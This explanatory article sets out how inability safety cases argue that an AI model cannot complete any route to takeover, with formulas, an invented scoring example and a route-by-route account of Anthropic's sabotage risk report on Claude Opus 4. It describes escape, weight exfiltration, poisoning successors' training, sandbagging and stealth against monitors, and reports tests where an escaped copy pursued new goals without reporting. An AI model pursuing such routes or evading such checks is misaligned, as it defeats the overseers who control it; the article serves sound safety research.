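# Safety cases that argue an AI model cannot complete any route to takeover

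## What is an inability safety case?

An inability safety case is an argument that an AI model is safe because it lacks the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. Its central claim, called the inability argument, is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried and nobody stopped it. The most ambitious versions concern AI takeover, in which AI systems, through their own actions, gain power that people cannot take back.

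### Safety cases

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. At the time, companies in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly assured safety by following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could comply with every rule without thinking hard about how its own system might fail. The defence and aerospace industries and the makers of self-driving cars later adopted safety cases too.

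AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a system's safety in a given use and setting. A safety case has three basic parts. A claim is a statement the developer wants others to accept, for instance that a model cannot break into a well-defended network. Evidence is any observable fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result or an expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It usually splits a large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for evidence to support. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds, and the objective, meaning what counts as safe enough.

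The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until there is a persuasive argument that it is safe. Good test scores alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why those scores are enough. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the argument if they were true.

Safety engineers have complained that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, developers tend to start from the finished model and report that they could find nothing wrong with it. Inability cases are especially open to this complaint because nearly all their evidence comes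 from testing an existing model.

### Four reasons why a model might be safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and explains them as reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. For an inability argument, the reason is that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. That reason holds without any locks or guards, and an inability argument is likewise supposed to hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to run.

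In a control argument, developers accept that the model might be dangerous if left alone, but argue that monitoring, isolation and other restrictions stop it from doing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the model could cause a catastrophe and try to show that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, they rely on the judgment of AI advisers, at least as credible as human experts, that the model is safe.

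An inability argument is about a model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, while a trustworthiness argument is about its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as models grew more powerful.

### The standard argument, step by step

The same paper lays out the usual form of an inability argument as six claims, all of which have to be true.

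1. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an adversary, has listed the strategies by which a model or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them. One strategy on the paper's own list is for a model to survive and copy itself on the internet, earning money until it has built up significant financial resources.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks: safe test tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategy. For the self-copying model, the example is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, through a web browser.
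3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task itself, for example on records of people doing it.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the period of use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at thinking up strategies, compared with malicious users and with the model itself.

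In the second step, failure at a task is stronger evidence than success. A model that cannot open an account for odd jobs presumably cannot run a profitable business online, so its failure is evidence that it cannot carry out the whole strategy. If the model does open the account, it may still be incapable of the rest of the plan, and the developer loses only one reason for confidence.

The fourth claim is needed because a model can score badly for reasons other than inability. Clymer and colleagues list several ways in which fine-tuning can fall short at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. The model might be able to do the task by a method that the human examples do not show. There might be too few examples, or the training might go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They also mention sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance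 in a test. They prefer training on human demonstrations to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model happens to try.

Claims five and six go beyond what a test can measure directly. Users run models with scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools or helps it work through a task, and better scaffolding can improve performance long after release. A red team will also miss some strategies. Clymer and colleagues address both problems mainly with a margin of safety. The developer also tests the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, a moderate improvement or a somewhat cleverer plan should not be enough to make it dangerous.

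They rated inability arguments "strong" for practicality and for the confidence the arguments could give, but "weak" for how far the arguments scale. The "weak" rating is true almost by definition, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the list, which include making enough money online to pay for its own copies.

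### Takeover, routes and what they require

The standard argument covers every kind of catastrophe, including those caused by terrorists who use a model as an assistant. Takeover is narrower because the model itself acts. The nearest official term is "loss of control", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, which is the one that matters for takeover, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by handing over so many decisions.

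A route is a sequence of steps by which an AI system could bring about takeover or a comparable catastrophe. Anthropic calls this a "pathway" in its reports. A threat model describes a route along with who or what could cause the harm and under what conditions. A prerequisite is anything the model must be able to do for the route to work, and a route's capability bundle is the full set of its prerequisites. An unlisted route is one that would work but is missing from the safety case.

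Suppose a family in London plans to drive to a wedding in France. They have a car, money, a ferry booking and a week off work, but no passports. They will be stopped at the port, and a faster car or a bigger budget would not help. Someone could show that the family will miss the wedding without examining the car, but would have to search the house thoroughly enough to be sure it contains no passports, and check that the family has no other way of getting there.

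*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a safety-case framework for models that might manipulate people, similarly distinguishes direct from indirect evidence that an AI model is unable to do something dangerous. The evidence is direct if the model tries the dangerous action, or something close to it, and fails. It is indirect if it shows that the model lacks a skill the action requires. Nobody can run the direct test for takeover, so developers rely mostly on indirect evidence.

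Experts do not agree on the exact combination of skills that takeover would require, or at what level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The candidates it lists include long-term planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication. Stealth and situational awareness also recur in developers' published safety cases. Stealth is the ability to act without being noticed by the model's overseers. Situational awareness is the model's ability to discover and use facts about itself and its deployment, such as whether its current task is a test. Google DeepMind built its case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro on these two skills. Anthropic organises its reports around sabotage, by which it means autonomous misaligned action that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

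Self-replication shows how a single missing ability can block a route to takeover. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. A model that cannot pass them cannot copy itself to a computer it rents. But findings like this go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

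For this reason, developers set a capability threshold below the point at which a model can do everything on the list. When a model reaches that threshold, their own rules call for stronger safeguards or a stronger safety argument. Some also set a lower alert threshold so that they know when a model is getting close.

### Why developers began with inability

Developers were making this argument before anyone wrote it down. When a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, finds none and releases it, it is assuming, without saying so, that a model too weak to do harm is safe to release. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls inability "the implicit argument" whenever capability tests are used to show safety. The template, which AISI wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, makes the reasoning explicit for cyberattacks. It splits the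 overall risk into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrates on the easiest ones, on the grounds that a model that can't carry out an easy attack very likely can't carry out a hard one.

The other attraction is that the developer doesn't have to establish the model's propensities. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a capability, a propensity to use it harmfully and an environment that gives the opportunity. If the capability is missing, even a model with a harmful propensity can't cause loss of control. Alignment, the property of using one's capabilities as people intend, is hard to demonstrate, because a misaligned model could behave well for as long as it expected scrutiny. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises much else in the DeepMind case but credits its inability claim with avoiding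 this harder problem. The advantage is incomplete because sandbagging also depends on propensity, so a developer who relies on test failures is still assuming something about how the model behaves in tests.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what an early case might look like. It covers an imaginary model that has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and is available to anyone with a free online account. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one. Under the case's objective, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

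The argument is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, since it crosses none of a set of capability red lines. The evidence would include a report on how the developer identified the risks, a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, the test results, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much later improvements might raise the model's abilities.

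The term "red lines" comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the product of a series of international meetings on AI safety. Only some of its items suit an inability case. A developer can test for the red line that no system should be *able* to copy or improve itself without human approval, because it limits capability. The red line against actions that unduly increase a system's power limits conduct, so a developer would first have to work out which abilities such conduct requires.

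Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim that a case built like this would be sound, even for near-term systems. The weakest step is probably the one from the red lines to the objective. Tests can show that a model scores below some level on some tasks, but no test score converts into a yearly probability of one in ten million. Someone has to argue that models below the red lines are that safe, and Buhl and colleagues call justifying thresholds a core challenge for inability arguments.

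They also did not expect the approach to last. If capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will then have to argue that the dangerous abilities will not lead to harm. AISI likewise thinks confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, though it expects narrower inability claims to remain part of other arguments. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Part of this shift has already happened. A safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's, relies mainly on control, and its authors see strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether.

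## How does a list of routes become an argument that none is open?

A model would have to meet every prerequisite of at least one route to take over. To argue that it cannot, a developer therefore has to show that each route on the list has at least one missing prerequisite, which can differ from route to route.

### The logic in words and symbols

Let R be the set of routes. Each route r has a capability bundle B(r), and for every capability c in that bundle the route requires some level t(r, c). The model's actual level is m(c). A route is open if the model reaches the required level on everything in the bundle, so the model can succeed if

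∃ r ∈ R such that ∀ c ∈ B(r): m(c) ≥ t(r, c)

In words, there is at least one route on which the model has every prerequisite. The safety case has to establish the opposite:

∀ r ∈ R, ∃ c ∈ B(r) such that m(c) < t(r, c)

This means that the model lacks at least one prerequisite on every route. Strictly, the argument requires R to contain every route that would work, but a developer has only the routes that somebody has thought of.

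To rule out a single route, the developer needs to show only that the model lacks one of the things the route requires. But the safety case must rule out every route, because the model needs only one. If the developer has closed eight routes out of nine, the model may still be able to complete the ninth. A reviewer who wants to defeat the case can therefore focus on the route that the developer has the weakest argument against.

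A route's bundle of prerequisites should include only capabilities the route cannot succeed without. Because a single gap closes the route, a developer may be tempted to add capabilities that are merely useful, but a model that lacks one of those may still succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, criticise a similar mistake in formulas that multiply risk factors together. If one factor is zero, the whole score is zero, which is right only if that factor is strictly necessary. They point out that a single action can do lasting damage after the system responsible has stopped running, and that a model without direct access to tools can still have effects through people who act on what it writes. The developer must therefore argue, for each prerequisite, both that the model lacks it and that the route fails without it.

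Safety engineers have long drawn this structure as a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. Regulators including the US Federal Aviation Administration require fault trees, according to *PFL* (2023), a paper on a formal logic for them. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes the gates where branches meet: an AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate does so if any one of them does. For takeover, the prerequisites of each route would meet at an AND gate, and the routes would meet at an OR gate above.

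The engineers' terms also apply here. A minimal cut set contains just enough events to bring the system down, and corresponds to the full bundle of prerequisites for one route. A minimal path set contains just enough components to keep the system running if they all work. It corresponds to a set of missing prerequisites that closes every route. Anyone making an inability case is trying to find such a set.

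### An invented example

Suppose a developer scores a model out of 10 on five capabilities and lists three routes to takeover. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without help, and cyber is the ability to break into computer systems. The successor is the next model the developer trains. The numbers are invented.

| Route | What it requires | What the model has | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
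| Escape and independent operation | Autonomy 7, cyber 7 | Autonomy 8, cyber 4 | Cyber |
| Sabotage of a successor's training | AI research 6, stealth 7 | AI research 6, stealth 5 | Stealth |
| Steering officials' decisions | Persuasion 7, stealth 5 | Persuasion 5, stealth 5 | Persuasion |

No route is open, so the case holds if the scores are right and there is no fourth route. But it is fragile because each route lacks only one prerequisite, and an error in any one of the three low scores could invalidate the case.

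If the model's autonomy rises from 8 to 10, no route opens. Only the escape route requires autonomy, and the model already had enough of it, but its cyber score is still too low for that route. The same two-point gain in stealth, from 5 to 7, would open the sabotage route, because the model already has the AI research score that the route requires.

The developer would be in a better position if the model scored below 7 on cyber and below 5 on stealth. The low cyber score would close the escape route and the low stealth score would close the other two, whatever the remaining three scores were. This model just misses that position because its stealth score is 5, the minimum needed for steering officials, so the case must also rely on its weak persuasion.

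Adding up a model's scores would not help the developer judge whether it is dangerous. A model that scores 10 each for autonomy, AI research and persuasion, 6 for cyber and 4 for stealth totals 40 out of 50 and has no open route. A model that scores 7 for persuasion, 5 for stealth and zero for everything else totals 12, and it can steer officials. Such a lopsided model is unlikely to exist, but it shows that no single threshold, on the total or on one capability, separates safe models from dangerous ones. A model becomes dangerous when its scores together meet the requirements of any one route.

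*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) makes much the same point about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every area. People worried about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, so a system with only those abilities would be just as worrying. Many different combinations of abilities might be equally dangerous. An AI would only have to be ahead on the dimensions of intelligence that some route requires, which answers the common objection that no AI will be ahead on all of them.

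Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a rule of thumb in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses the model or that it is misaligned. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities and left it to later research to find the worst combinations.

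The required levels can also change while the model stays the same. Sotala notes that how much offensive ability is dangerous depends on how good the world's defences are. In the example, the cyber requirement of 7 might become 8 after a round of security improvements, or 5 if defenders grew careless.

Stealth is an extreme case because a model needs it only if somebody is watching. If nobody were, neither bundle would include stealth, and the sabotage route would be open because the model already has AI research at 6. So the argument that a route is blocked because the model lacks enough stealth holds only where there is some oversight. This is weaker than the strict inability claim, which is supposed to hold even if nobody stops the model.

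### Where separate thresholds mislead

If routes require combinations, a developer who sets a capability threshold for each ability separately can go wrong in two ways.

A model can cross a threshold while no route is open. Suppose the developer in the example has set a threshold of 7 for every capability. The model's autonomy of 8 exceeds it, even though the model can't complete any route on the list. This false alarm is still useful, because the developer learns that cyber is the only capability the model still lacks for escape. But after several false alarms, a developer may be tempted to raise the threshold or explain away the next alarm, which might be real.

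The more dangerous mistake is to overlook that strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. The table treats every required level as a hard minimum, but real requirements may be more flexible. Suppose the escape route opens whenever autonomy and cyber add up to at least 14 and neither is below 4. A model with 7 in each can still take the route, and so can a model with autonomy 10 and cyber 4. Raising autonomy to 10, which opened no route under the old rule, now opens the escape route even though cyber is still at 4, three points below its threshold in the table.

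It isn't hard to see how autonomy could compensate for weak hacking. A model that has a 1% chance of success each time it tries, and can keep trying without supervision, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. On the other hand, each failure is a chance for somebody to notice. Clymer and colleagues give a simple formula for the probability that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one:

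P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of ending in discovery, a model that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught will succeed only 10% of the time. How far autonomy can make up for a lack of cyber skill therefore depends on stealth, which was not in the bundle. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which Clymer and colleagues doubt because a model that fails without being caught may learn something about the defences.

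Sienicki and Sienicki offer a more general way of writing down such trade-offs. They give each route k a score between zero and one:

ρ<sub>k</sub> = σ(b<sub>0</sub> + Σ b<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub> + Σ b<sub>ij</sub> z<sub>i</sub> z<sub>j</sub>)

The z's are the properties that matter on the route, such as capability, autonomy and access to outside systems. The b's are weights, and b<sub>0</sub> sets the starting point. The last sum runs over pairs of properties, so that two of them can count for more together than separately. The function σ converts the result to a value between zero and one. Because the terms are added, a large one can offset a small one, and several moderate changes can together produce a steep rise. Sienicki and Sienicki present the formula as an illustration and have not estimated any of the weights. They also warn that putting properties on a common scale from zero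 to one does not make them interchangeable. The same applies to scores out of 10.

The score in this formula never reaches zero, however weak the model is on any one property. If a route is impossible without some capability, whoever uses the formula has to add that restriction separately and justify it. An inability argument depends on such restrictions. Without them, enough strength elsewhere could offset any weakness, so no single low score would rule out a route, and the developer would have to show that the whole combination falls short.

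Most routes probably allow some trade-off between capabilities, but below a certain level of one capability, no amount of the others helps. In the modified example, that minimum is 4. Compensation need not defeat the argument, but it changes the threshold the developer has to use. The requirement of 7 is what a balanced model would need. To close the route using cyber alone, the developer would have to show that cyber is below 4, and this model scores exactly 4. The route is still closed, since 8 and 4 add up to only 12, but the developer can no longer prove this without measuring autonomy too.

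### Help from outside

Others can also supply a missing prerequisite. Shevlane and colleagues observe that a user might provide a capability that the model lacks, or the model might outsource the work to people, such as crowdworkers, or to other AI systems. The argument therefore depends on whichever is higher, what the model can do itself or what it can get others to do for it.

Getting help takes some ability, so the clearest way to include it is to add a route. Suppose that escape with hired help requires autonomy 7, to run the operation, and persuasion 5, to recruit somebody with good enough cyber skills. The model in the example has autonomy 8 and persuasion 5, so the case that held for three routes fails for four, even though the model hasn't changed. Its cyber score of 4 no longer rules out escape, because the recruit can supply the cyber skills.

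There is some evidence that one AI system can supply abilities another lacks. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that two models of that time completed a misuse task 43% of the time when combined, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. A person had decided in advance how to divide the work, so the experiment is weaker evidence that a model could organise such a combination by itself.

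Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a thousand copies with cyber 4 would presumably add more labour than skill. Even so, Clymer and colleagues think that many AI systems might together manage something that none could manage alone, as large groups of people do, by sharing what they find out. They suggest testing this by measuring how the quality of the work changes as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The systems might sandbag more in larger groups, although Clymer and colleagues expect that evaluators could detect extreme cases by checking a random sample of the output. A test of one copy cannot show what thousands could do together, and it is impractical to test thousands together the way developers test a single model.

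Tools, including scaffolding, can fill a gap too. A developer might argue that the model has no access to the tools it would need. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that this argument gets weaker as models become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could gain access that nobody meant to give it.

### From a graph of capabilities to a probability

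Balesni and colleagues also describe how to get from test results to a judgement about a dangerous capability. They think most tests for such capabilities follow four steps, even if the evaluators do not state every step.

1. Define the capability graph. Evaluators work out which capabilities matter for a threat and draw them as points, with arrows to show which depend on or influence which others. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. The dangerous capability itself, such as being able to escape and operate independently, is called C<sub>1</sub>.
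2. Define the tasks. Each task measures one or several of the capabilities in the graph.
3. Run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the model can solve that task.
4. Combine those probabilities into an overall probability that the model has C<sub>1</sub>.

According to Balesni and colleagues, evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities. The four steps are therefore mostly a reconstruction of what evaluators implicitly assume. If the tasks are so hard that every probability comes out as zero, evaluators can break them into smaller steps and estimate from those.

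A list of routes with their bundles is a simple capability graph with two layers. A fuller graph can have more layers, for example to show the narrower skills that cyber depends on. It also shows which prerequisites the routes share. In the example, stealth would appear once, with arrows to both sabotage and steering officials, so a reader could see that a mistake about stealth affects both routes.

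A developer who is confident that a model lacks one prerequisite for a route can ignore the others, as long as strength in the others cannot make up for the missing one. Suppose tests leave an 80% chance that the model has enough autonomy to escape and a 10% chance that it has enough cyber skill. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 8%. If every model with enough cyber skill also has enough autonomy, the chance is 10%. It cannot be higher, because the chance of having both prerequisites never exceeds the chance of having the less likely one.

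The bare logic needs only one dependable gap per route, but Balesni and colleagues require more. They want the graph to contain every relevant capability, and they want each one tested unless failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones. In the invented example, the developer could make the case with only the scores for cyber, stealth and persuasion. But without a score for AI research, the developer would not know that the sabotage route is one capability away from opening, and without a score for autonomy, it could not check for compensation.

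The paper's main subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Balesni and colleagues split the risk of harm from scheming, over the whole life of the system, into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability that the model can scheme depends on its capability, and they call an argument that this probability is close to zero a scheming inability argument. The probability that the model will scheme if it can depends on its propensity, and they consider the science of this too immature to be a core part of a safety case. The last factor is the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome. A developer can argue that this is low because the model couldn't cause the harm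 even without any control measures. The list of routes is part of this argument, which is called the harm inability argument.

If the factors are 50%, 10% and 2%, the risk is 0.1%. A developer who cannot say anything about the model's propensities can set the middle factor to 100%, which raises the risk to 1%. Setting the first factor to 100% as well raises it to 2%, and the argument then depends only on the last factor.

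Balesni and colleagues do not think a safety case has to end in a number, and they expect that numbers produced with current methods would very likely be badly calibrated. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that a developer needs to get only one of the factors close to zero. It leaves out harm that does not involve scheming by the model, such as when somebody trains a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised. They also allow a harm inability argument to be limited to one setting. A model with superhuman persuasion skills could not use them if it only sorted items into categories and had no room to write out its reasoning.

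They then try both inability arguments on an imaginary agent that prepares training data for other models inside an AI company. It can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and they expected leading developers to have such agents by early 2026. The agent does well on most tests of whether it can reason about scheming in plain view, so the developer can't make the scheming inability argument. It also does well on many tests of harmful capabilities, and it succeeds about half the time in a simulation of one kind of sabotage. These results rule out the harm inability argument too, and would do so even if the agent had done badly on other routes.

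### How the risks add up

Suppose a safety case lists nine routes, and the evidence leaves each one with a 1% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open depends on how the routes are related.

If nine routes to takeover each have a 1% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is at most 9%, the sum of the nine chances. It reaches 9% only if no two routes can be open at the same time. It is 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 8.6%, if the routes are independent, and 1% if they are always either all open or all closed.

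Clymer and colleagues discuss the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, with n as the number of separate AI subsystems and p as the chance that each causes an unacceptable outcome. They call this risk model naive, partly because a developer who sees one failed attempt can act before the next. For routes, independence is doubtful because different routes often share prerequisites and tests. If five of the nine routes are closed only because the model lacks stealth, and the stealth test is faulty, all five may be open. A model that sandbagged throughout could make every test wrong. The total of 1% is then less comforting than it looks, because it is the chance that the developer is wrong about every route.

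The developer also has to justify the 1% for each route. Suppose each route has two prerequisites, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has each of them. Multiplying these chances gives 1%, but this is valid only if the prerequisites are independent. If a general improvement in the model tends to bring both at once, the chance could be as high as 10% for each route. Dependence between routes lowers the chance that at least one is open, but dependence between a single route's prerequisites raises the chance that the model has them all.

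There is a bound that holds regardless of how anything is related. Take the least likely prerequisite on each route, and add up those probabilities across the list:

P(at least one listed route is open) ≤ Σ<sub>r</sub> min<sub>c ∈ B(r)</sub> P(m(c) ≥ t(r, c))

With nine routes at 10% each, the bound is 90%, which is too high to be useful. To bring it down to 1%, the developer would have to find a single prerequisite on each route that the model has at most about a 0.11% chance of possessing. Several half-convincing gaps on the same route lower the bound only if the developer can show that the doubts about them are largely independent. In that case, two gaps with a 10% doubt each are as good as one with a 1% doubt.

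The same arithmetic applies to confidence in the argument itself. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small fragment of an inability case about cyberattacks, based on AISI's template. The fragment has seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. When they tried lower, made-up confidences, including 60% for one of the main claims, multiplying them gave an overall confidence of about 20%. Adding up the doubts about each component instead gives a guaranteed minimum for the overall confidence, which in this case was zero.

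Barrett and colleagues suspect that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach for claims that involve judgements about the future. They think the outlook might be better if several different arguments supported the same claim. For a route, these would be separate reasons why it is closed. Targets can also be far more demanding than 95%. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary case allowed a one in ten million chance of disaster per year. Split equally among nine routes, that is one in 90 million each, with nothing left for a route that nobody listed.

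## How has Anthropic argued its case route by route?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the fullest public arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was a practice run covering Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's rules did not yet require such a report, because the company judged Opus 4 to be below its threshold for automated AI research.

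Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It gave no probability because it thought the routes were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. Readers therefore cannot add up the risks of the separate routes. The argument instead relies on rating each reason for reassurance as "weak", "moderate" or "strong".

### Nine routes and three claims

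Each of the nine routes ends in an outcome that would make a later catastrophe more likely, not in the catastrophe itself. One such outcome is a hidden flaw in Anthropic's code that a future model could exploit. Anthropic expected nearly all of the risk to pass through these intermediate outcomes or similar ones that the same defences would address. Seven of the routes involve Anthropic's own use of Claude, where the model gets powerful tools earliest and where sabotage could do the most to change the course of AI development.

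Before going through the routes, Anthropic made three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when somebody tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

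Claims 1 and 2 are about capability, but claim 3 is about propensity, so this was never a pure inability case.

The evidence for claim 1 came from capability tests and everyday use. Opus 4 often made clear errors even on small software projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get its best performance. It sometimes got two- and three-digit sums wrong, and it tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. Anthropic therefore doubted that it could carry out a plan with many steps.

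For claim 2, Anthropic ran three tests of stealth. One, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it far easier to catch than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another test, Opus 4 was about as good as Sonnet 3.7 at deliberately doing poor research without being noticed. In the third, which tested whether it could misbehave rarely enough to slip past occasional checks, it did extremely badly in the conditions closest to real use. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had elicited the model's best performance, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve these results.

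Claim 3 rests mainly on an alignment audit, which used many kinds of test to search for harmful goals and behaviour. Anthropic found no dangerous goals that held across situations, but acknowledged that Opus 4 might still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated cases.

### How much missing capability counts for

For each route, Anthropic considered four sources of reassurance: what the model can do, what it tends to do, how well people could detect and respond to bad behaviour, and anything specific to that route. It also judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be.

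| Route | Misaligned actions required | Missing capability as a reason for reassurance | Highest-rated other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread underperformance in safety research | Many, simple | Weak | Lack of propensity (strong) |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Not rated | Lack of propensity, monitoring (moderate) |
| Hidden flaws in code for later models to exploit | Few, complex | Not rated | Lack of propensity, monitoring, security (moderate) |
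| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderately many, moderately complex | Not rated | Lack of propensity (strong) |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Few, simple | Weak | Lack of propensity (moderate) |
| Escape and independent operation | Few, complex | Moderate | High odds of detection (strong) |
| A lasting unauthorised copy inside Anthropic | Moderately many, complex | Moderate | Lack of propensity (moderate) |
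| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Not rated | Lack of propensity, monitoring, limited use (moderate) |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Not rated | Lack of propensity, limited use (strong) |

Anthropic rated missing capability as a moderate reason for reassurance on two routes, weak on two, and strong on none. These ratings understate its importance, because Anthropic rated a limitation only where it directly stops the model. More often, a limitation makes a simple defence good enough. For example, the strong rating for detection on the escape route depends on claims 1 and 2. Anthropic thought Opus 4 would very probably reveal its plan in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded.

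On most of the complex routes, Opus 4 therefore fails for lack of stealth, so the argument holds only where there is some monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that its argument depended on its capability findings, its alignment findings and its safeguards, and that a substantial change in any of them could substantially raise the risk.

Capability limits reassured Anthropic most about routes that require long, reliable and unnoticed work. A few unmistakable sabotage attempts could lead the company to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. To complete a long and difficult plan, the model would have to avoid every obvious slip, which claims 1 and 2 make unlikely. Widespread underperformance in research takes much less skill, but a model that did it often enough to matter would probably need a consistent motive, and Anthropic expected to have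 seen signs of one.

Leaks were the hardest route to rule out because neither argument helps much against a single simple action. Opus 4 would need little skill to post confidential documents it could already read. Most technical employees had broad access to such documents, and the agents working for them could have the same access. Anthropic had some precautions against agents sending data to the internet but applied them inconsistently. Its capability argument was that agents often fumble with unfamiliar tools, so there was a significant chance that most early attempts would fail visibly.

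The evidence about propensity was better, but not conclusive. In a small test of 11 scenarios, each run ten times, Opus 4 came across apparent evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and never leaked anything. In other simulations, with more extreme wrongdoing and unusual instructions, it did act as a whistleblower. Anthropic said its methods were far from being able to rule out rare behaviour that a model could carry out in a single conversation.

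Anthropic considered leaks the most likely of the nine routes to lead to a significant incident, but also the furthest removed from catastrophe. It lists them only because it assumes that its own work reduces the risk from AI on balance, so damage to the company increases that risk. A reader who doubts this assumption has less reason to count leaks as a route.

Anthropic had no direct test of the crucial step in the escape route, which is copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server. It thought an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions was unlikely to manage this, though it did not rule it out. In alignment tests, Opus 4 did not try to escape on its own initiative, even when escape looked likely to succeed. But when testers simulated a copy already running outside, the copy was very likely to pursue whatever goals its new instructions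 set and unlikely to report what had happened. Anthropic therefore got less reassurance from the model's propensities here than on some other routes, and relied partly on the judgement that an escaped Opus 4 could not do much irreversible harm.

Under the heading "Other Pathways", Anthropic acknowledged that many more routes exist and said it did not believe anyone understood the full range deeply. It argued that the same evidence would largely deal with any other sabotage route that posed a severe risk, not that its list was sufficient. Anthropic called this a narrower claim, but it still covers routes that nobody has described. The claim is plausible for long, complicated routes, because claims 1 and 2 would apply to them. For a route that took one simple action, the argument would have the same weakness as it does for leaks.

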